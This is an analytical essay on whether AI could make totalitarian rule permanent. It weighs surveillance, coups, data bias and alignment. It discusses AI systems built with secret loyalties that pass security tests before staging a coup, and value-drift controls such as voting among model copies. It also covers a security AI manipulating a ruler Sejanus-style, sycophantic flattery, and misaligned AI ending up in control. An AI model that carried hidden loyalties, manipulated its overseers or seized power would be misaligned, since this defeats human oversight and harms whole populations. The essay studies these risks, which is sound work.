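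Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) and apply it to democracies too. They describe three ways AI could let a tiny group seize power without winning over soldiers and officials. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty that pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and planning. None of these routes requires an existing dictatorship, so they help explain how a lasting one might begin.

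Automating an army reduces the risk that troops will refuse an order, but increases the risk that someone other than the ruler will take control. A mutiny takes many people, while one programmer with a hidden way into the software might be enough to capture an automated army. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a country's enemies and people at the companies that build its military among those who might try.

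Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, also starts from the reluctance of human enforcers, who "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, which supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. He worries most about four tools:

- **Autonomous weapons.** Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen around.
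- **Surveillance.** AI could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
- **Propaganda.** An AI companion that had known someone for years could gradually shape all of that person's opinions.
- **Strategic advice.** A "virtual Bismarck" could plan diplomacy, war and economic policy, and work out how best to use the other three tools.

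The second tool bears on Caplan's objection that cameras would do little to expose party members who hid their doubts. If AI could infer those doubts from years of messages and conversations, it would do what he expected brain scans to do. But Amodei is predicting what much more powerful AI could do, and he gives no test in which a system has done it. His evidence on propaganda is also weak. He cites people who have fallen in love with chatbots or developed delusions while using them, which shows that AI can deeply influence some users, but not that a government could convert a population.

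Strategic advice from an AI might prevent the blunders dictators make when subordinates are afraid to warn them, since an AI has no career or family to protect. But Amodei himself lists sycophancy among the faults AI systems have already shown, and a dictator who demands loyalty from his machines may well get flattery.

Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party most likely to misuse these tools, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. Democracies have safeguards against using the army against the public, but he fears AI could bypass them because so few people would need to take part.

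### A ruler that does not age

A dictator with obedient machines would still need a successor. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could also remove this need, by pursuing the same goals for millions of years. The argument applies to any institution with a fixed purpose, including one that protects democracy.

The institution first has to record its goals in enough detail. Later readers of a constitution have to guess what its writers would have thought about problems they never met, but a digital mind that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders could answer such questions. The institution would store copies of this mind in many places and use error correction to keep them identical. In its simplest form, this means comparing several copies of the same data and keeping whatever most of them contain. The chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially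 as the number of copies grows. Running the mind reliably for *w* steps would take a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is huge.

Error correction protects stored data, but an AI that governs has to keep learning, and what it learns could gradually change its goals, a problem called value drift. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several defences. For an important decision, the institution can start up fresh copies of the original mind, which have had no time to drift. It can give them the facts in different orders, because a verdict that depends on the order is suspect. It can often reset its everyday systems to a thoroughly tested state, and have less experienced copies supervise the ones that must run for longer. If the copies keep changing their minds in response to a particular argument, it can shield them from that argument, or even stop all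 progress in philosophy and technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a simple version in which a regime saves a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its AI workforce with new copies.

A majority vote can correct most of the remaining random errors. Suppose five copies judge a case independently, and each is wrong 1% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 0.0000098. The chance that four or five are wrong adds almost nothing. The vote therefore fails about once in 100,000 decisions, compared with once in 100 for a single copy.

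Voting works only if the copies make their mistakes independently, and copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. If one case in a thousand misleads all five in the same way, the vote fails at least once in a thousand decisions, about a hundred times as often as the calculation suggests. Adding more copies does not reduce these shared errors. Finnveden and colleagues recommend using votes only to guard against drift that is effectively random, and rely on testing and supervision for the rest. But the testers may be copies of the same model and share its blind spots.

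It is also unclear how much a regime would gain from a leader who never ages. An AI could be such a leader, and unlike Big Brother it could actually make the decisions. Caplan thinks succession did more than anything else to change the Soviet Union and China. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a contrasting analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons. But the average may be a poor guide to the worst cases, since Stalin and Mao both held power until they died.

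### Why the argument assumes no rivals

A stronger neighbour could still conquer a regime with all these protections. Finnveden and colleagues therefore assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an institution could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people and watch everyone as closely as necessary. It would probably only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, matching its strength or escaping into space. Natural disasters would be unlikely to end it, because it could keep copies of everything important around the world and use energy sources that do not need sunlight.

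Dominance also makes it easier to engineer a loyal AI. A regime with rivals has to keep up with their best AI, whereas one without any can use weaker systems and spend years checking their reasoning. It can also accept the limits that resets and forbidden ideas put on its AI. A regime with rivals faces a new form of Caplan's totalitarian dilemma, because the precautions that keep its AI loyal may also make it less capable, and less cautious rivals could overtake the regime.

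MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how one country might get far enough ahead. If AI makes growth accelerate, a small head start can become an enormous one. In their example, an economy's size at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *t*², and the leader is one unit of time ahead of the follower. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large when the follower is at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large when the follower is at *t* = 2, although both are on the same growth path. The example leaves out copying by the follower, which Caplan expected to stop one country from using a breakthrough to subdue the rest.

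Amodei thinks AI-backed repression could last even without a dominant power. If several countries had comparable AI and none could defeat the others, each could still hold down its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. He compares the result to the rival blocs in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two states might make such a stalemate permanent by building AI systems to enforce a treaty between them indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. Such a treaty might provide the permanent peace that Goldstein thought would suit the Party, but each government would first have to trust the machines that enforced it.

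*AGI and Lock-in* argues that such lasting rule is feasible but says little about how likely it is. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because it could survive that long while stagnating completely. They think it more likely than not that a regime could last even a trillion years, if no aliens intervene. They are least certain about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or owners intend. They suspect that enough time and effort would solve the version a dominant regime needs, since the regime could use AI of roughly human ability and check it slowly. They do not show that anyone will solve alignment before AGI is in wide use. If nobody does, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so failure would probably not bring back dictatorships that weaken with time.

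## The case that such a regime would still fail

Cheap AI would let a regime read everybody's messages, but the regime would still have to work out who means to overthrow it. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that no government can do this well across a whole population. Serious opponents are so rare that even with a very accurate detector, most of the people it flags are innocent.

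### A thousand plotters among sixteen million

Suppose a country the size of East Germany has 16 million people, of whom 1,000 are plotting against the government, and a detector that flags 99% of plotters and clears 99% of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 160,000 innocent people, so only about one in 163 suspects would be a plotter. The police could set the detector to flag fewer people, but then it would miss more plotters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

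More accurate detection could change this arithmetic, so the claim that no amount of processing power can do so goes too far. A detector that was 99.99% accurate would flag only about 1,600 innocents. Two 99% detectors in a row would flag the same number if their mistakes were independent, and they would still catch 980 plotters. The Stasi had 91,000 full-time employees, so it could have investigated all the original suspects with fewer than two cases per employee. The harder problem is that people adapt. Once they know what attracts attention, they use coded language or leave their phones at home, and a second detector trained on the same old records will miss them too.

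A regime may also not mind punishing innocent people. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan, a Stanford professor who studies political communication in China, told the political scientist Rory Truex that Chinese officials accept a great many false positives to avoid missing a real threat, and will go as far as mass internment.

Doubters answer that people have less reason to obey if obedience does not protect them. During the pandemic, China gave everyone a coloured health code that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned some bank customers' codes red to stop them from protesting about their frozen savings, even though the customers had followed the health rules.

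But in the worked example, obedience still protects most people. An innocent person has a 1% chance of becoming a suspect and a plotter has a 99% chance, so people still have a strong reason not to plot. The main harm to the regime is the anger of 160,000 people and their families. Pan thinks such anger becomes dangerous only when it reaches a large share of the population, and that many people may welcome surveillance if the only effect they notice is less street crime. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, added in the same interview that more accurate surveillance may cause less of a backlash. This objection therefore weakens as AI improves.

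### Fear spoils the data

An AI system meant to detect disloyalty has to learn what disloyalty looks like, and frightened people hide it. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that officials in a dictatorship falsify the figures their careers depend on, and that a model trained on false figures gives false answers. It adds that models tend to reinforce their own biases, and that a dictatorship has few critics who can safely point this out. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had argued the opposite in 2018, saying that AI might turn centralized information, a handicap for dictators in the twentieth century, into a decisive advantage. The 2022 essay did not test its claims, which Farrell (2023) later called "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*.

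Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, pointed out that the data also crosses borders. AI built in democracies learns partly from text that dictatorships have shaped through censorship and propaganda. Open discussion in democracies, in turn, gives a dictatorship's censors examples of the dissent they have silenced at home. This essay too was mainly an argument, and it ended with a list of research questions.

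Eddie Yang had already tested part of this argument in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). He scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurate AI was at censoring. Accuracy fell furthest in crises, when people suddenly said what they had been hiding and the censors most needed the system to work. More data of the same kind barely helped, but Farrell reports that Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped a good deal.

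Observers disagree about how far foreign data can repair the problem. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, notes that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad, and he cites simulations in which imported data did not make up for the bias. Nathan Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist with an interest in the censors failing, but in the system he describes, AI makes only the first pass and human reviewers are still needed to decide the ambiguous cases. Censors also influence the foreign data. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) compares Baidu Baike, a government-backed encyclopedia with over 27 million entries, with the Chinese Wikipedia, which has 1.3 million. Waight, Yang and their co-authors (2026) have since shown in *Nature* that China's state-coordinated media can change how AI systems behave even where the Chinese government does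 not regulate them.

Caplan argues that free countries weaken a totalitarian regime by showing its officials a better life, but in Yang's experiment they also help its censors by providing useful data. A regime that conquered the world would remove the comparison but lose the data. A reader of Farrell's post recalled an old joke that if communism took over the world, the Soviets would keep Finland capitalist to find out what things cost.

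The loss would probably not bring the regime down. A world regime would inherit decades of uncensored writing, and a language model trained on it would still detect many complaints after the slang had changed. Governments have also survived for a long time without knowing what their people think. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, for most of that time without AI.

Bad information does more damage when it leads to bad decisions at the top. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*. In their model, repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones. That makes a serious mistake more likely. Orwell made much the same argument against Burnham. Both arguments are weaker when a regime has no strong enemies, because it can then survive its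 blunders.

### Coups from inside

A regime that could identify every rebel among the public would still face a threat from its own generals and ministers. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
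| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The count leaves out rulers who died naturally in office, as Stalin and Mao did, and those who left under their countries' own rules.

AI could help a ruler detect plots among the elite. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova 2026), a review of the research, explains that a dictator needs credible information about what the elite intend. Plotters have to talk to one another, and the elite is small enough that a ruler could have several AI systems and a trusted officer check every conversation. False alarms matter less among 500 senior officials than among 16 million citizens, because a 99% accurate detector would wrongly accuse only about five of the officials.

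Somebody has to run that system, though. If the ruler learns of plots only through his AI, the people in charge of it can hide their own plot and falsely accuse a rival of plotting. Stalin had a similar problem with his secret police, and had two successive chiefs, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, shot. Engineers who understand a country's most important AI system would be harder to replace. The ruler could divide control among several teams so that none could act alone, but he would then depend on a small elite again, which he wanted to avoid. He would also still need people to carry out his orders, and even if the regime saw everything, they could shirk, defect or disobey. Jie Lian calls this authoritarian AI's "last-mile problem" in an October 2026 article for the Journal of Democracy.

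AI therefore seems likely to reduce the number of people who could carry out a coup, but not to zero. Svolik's 68% may overstate how much this matters for permanence, because he counted the leaders who fell, not the regimes. Most coups replace one dictator with another. The Party in Oceania could survive any number of palace coups if each new leader were as committed as the last.

Even a small chance of reform at each change of leader adds up over time. If a regime changed its leader every 20 years, it would go through 50 changes in a thousand years. If each new leader had a 5% chance of being another Khrushchev or Deng who ends totalitarian rule, the regime would have about an 8% chance of surviving all 50 changes (0.95^50). With a 1% chance each time, its chance of survival would be about 61%. Nobody knows the true figure, but it would have to be extremely small for a regime to have a good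 chance of lasting for millennia.

### Machines a ruler cannot trust

A ruler who distrusted his engineers might try to rely on the AI itself. In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, Harari argues that this should make dictators nervous, because they control people mainly through terror, which doesn't work on a computer. Dictators also expect their subjects to know which official statements to ignore. Russians know not to rely on their constitution's guarantee of freedom of thought and speech, but a chatbot told to uphold Russian law might take it literally.

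Harari worries more that an AI could easily capture a dictatorship. It may have to manipulate only one suspicious man, whereas in a democracy it would have to get round courts, legislators and a free press. The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard, which for some years made Sejanus the most powerful man in Rome. Harari imagines a future dictator whose security system wakes him in the night to report that his defence minister is planning a coup. If the dictator always believes such warnings, the system is in effect ruling through him, but ignoring this one could get him killed.

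The constitution example is less convincing now. Language models handle hypocrisy well, and Pan says that Chinese ones stopped answering questions on censored topics after the government required it. But the control is clumsy. When Mao Zedong came up while she was asking DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about tickets for the Great Wall, it deleted the entire conversation.

Scott Veitch, who teaches law at the University of Hong Kong, makes a legal version of Harari's argument in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025). He points out that a state cannot jail an AI agent or frighten it into a confession, and that such agents can copy themselves and move across borders. They also cannot be loyal to a party or a nation, though they can imitate loyalty. He expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly for these reasons and partly because it will leave many citizens out of work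 and aggrieved.

But a ruler doesn't need to punish a machine that he can retrain or switch off, and imitation loyalty would be enough if it never lapsed. So the argument depends on alignment, which is still unreliable. A dictator probably couldn't yet get an AI he could trust with his life.

The ruler may only have to wait for alignment to improve. Until then, a cautious ruler could keep human officials in the most sensitive posts and accept the old weaknesses of relying on people. If alignment did not improve and rulers handed over power anyway, people might lose control to the AI systems themselves, as Finnveden and colleagues also expect. That would end the dictatorship without making its subjects any freer.

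### Blank paper

China had perhaps the most extensive surveillance in the world in November 2022, when crowds in several cities protested against its pandemic lockdowns. A fire in an apartment block in Urumqi had killed ten people, and many people blamed the restrictions for trapping the victims. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to look for. Some also made political demands. On 7 December the government eased the rules more than it had at any time since the pandemic began.

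Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens its controls until they provoke a backlash and then abruptly loosens them. Surveillance designed to pick out individuals worked poorly against a crowd that shared one grievance. But the economy was also under strain, so the protests were probably not the only reason the regime loosened its controls.

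The government relaxed the health rules but not its political control. The authorities detained or pressured some participants and suppressed public discussion of the protests. Cao Zhixin, a young editor at Peking University Press, had attended a vigil in Beijing. Police detained her in December and released her in April. The protests show that heavy surveillance does not prevent every crowd from forming. They are weaker evidence that it cannot keep a regime in power, because the Party remained in control and could pursue people individually after they had gone home. This fits the finding in *AI-tocracy* that police AI reduced unrest without eliminating it.

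Iran is a harsher example. Its government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking the rules. In January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The cameras had failed, and the regime survived because enough armed men obeyed orders to shoot at the crowds and because it brought in foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

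### Huxley's alternative

Peter Huber, an American lawyer and engineer, argued in *Orwell's Revenge* (1994), a reworking of the novel with essays, that Orwell had misunderstood the telescreen. In his view, a network that can carry pictures from every flat to the police can also carry messages between flats, and once people use it to talk and trade with each other, the Party loses its monopoly on information. If Huber is right, a regime that builds such a network gives its subjects a means to overthrow it.

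Events since 1994 have only partly supported him. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their AI models (the numbers that make up a trained system), so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and try to remove the censorship. Roberts suggests that a few citizens could use AI to search millions of government documents for corruption, which once took a whole organisation. But she observes that most people now get their answers from a handful of models, much as they once got them from a few television channels, and that this makes censorship easier. Whether the network frees people depends on who can alter it or switch it off, and in Oceania the Party would have that power.

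The American judge Richard Posner doubted that the novel was about technology at all. In "Orwell versus Huxley" (2000), he read both writers as satirists of their own times. The Party gets most of its power from propaganda, informers and torture, and it could manage without the telescreen. This weakens any argument that better telescreens alone would make its rule permanent, but it is less reassuring about AI that could also replace the informers and the police.

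Aldous Huxley had raised a different doubt in October 1949, in a letter thanking Orwell for a copy of the book. He doubted that the boot on the face could go on indefinitely and expected rulers to find less arduous and wasteful methods, like those in his own *Brave New World* (1932), where a world government breeds and conditions people to enjoy their place in society and gives them a pleasant drug. He predicted that within a generation rulers would be conditioning infants and using drugs and hypnosis to bring people into "loving their servitude", but this did not happen in that time.

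If he was right about the method, permanent rule becomes easier, because most of the objections to it depend on the population being frightened. Contented people do not hide their opinions, so they do not distort the regime's data. They have no reason to protest, and a successor who disliked cruelty would have no labour camps to close. Leaders would still compete for power and find it difficult to trust the AI. In Ord's terms, such a world would be closer to a desired dystopia than an enforced one.

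There is little evidence so far that AI can produce contentment on demand. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* warns that a flood of trivial AI-made videos could leave citizens happily passive, but this is a fear about the future. Roberts says that studies of targeted propaganda have not found large effects, and Pan doubts that the persuasion seen in experiments would survive an election in which every side uses the same tools. A totalitarian government would not allow that competition. Pan also told Truex that if people came to rely on a few models to write and to learn about the world, whoever controlled those models would have great influence.
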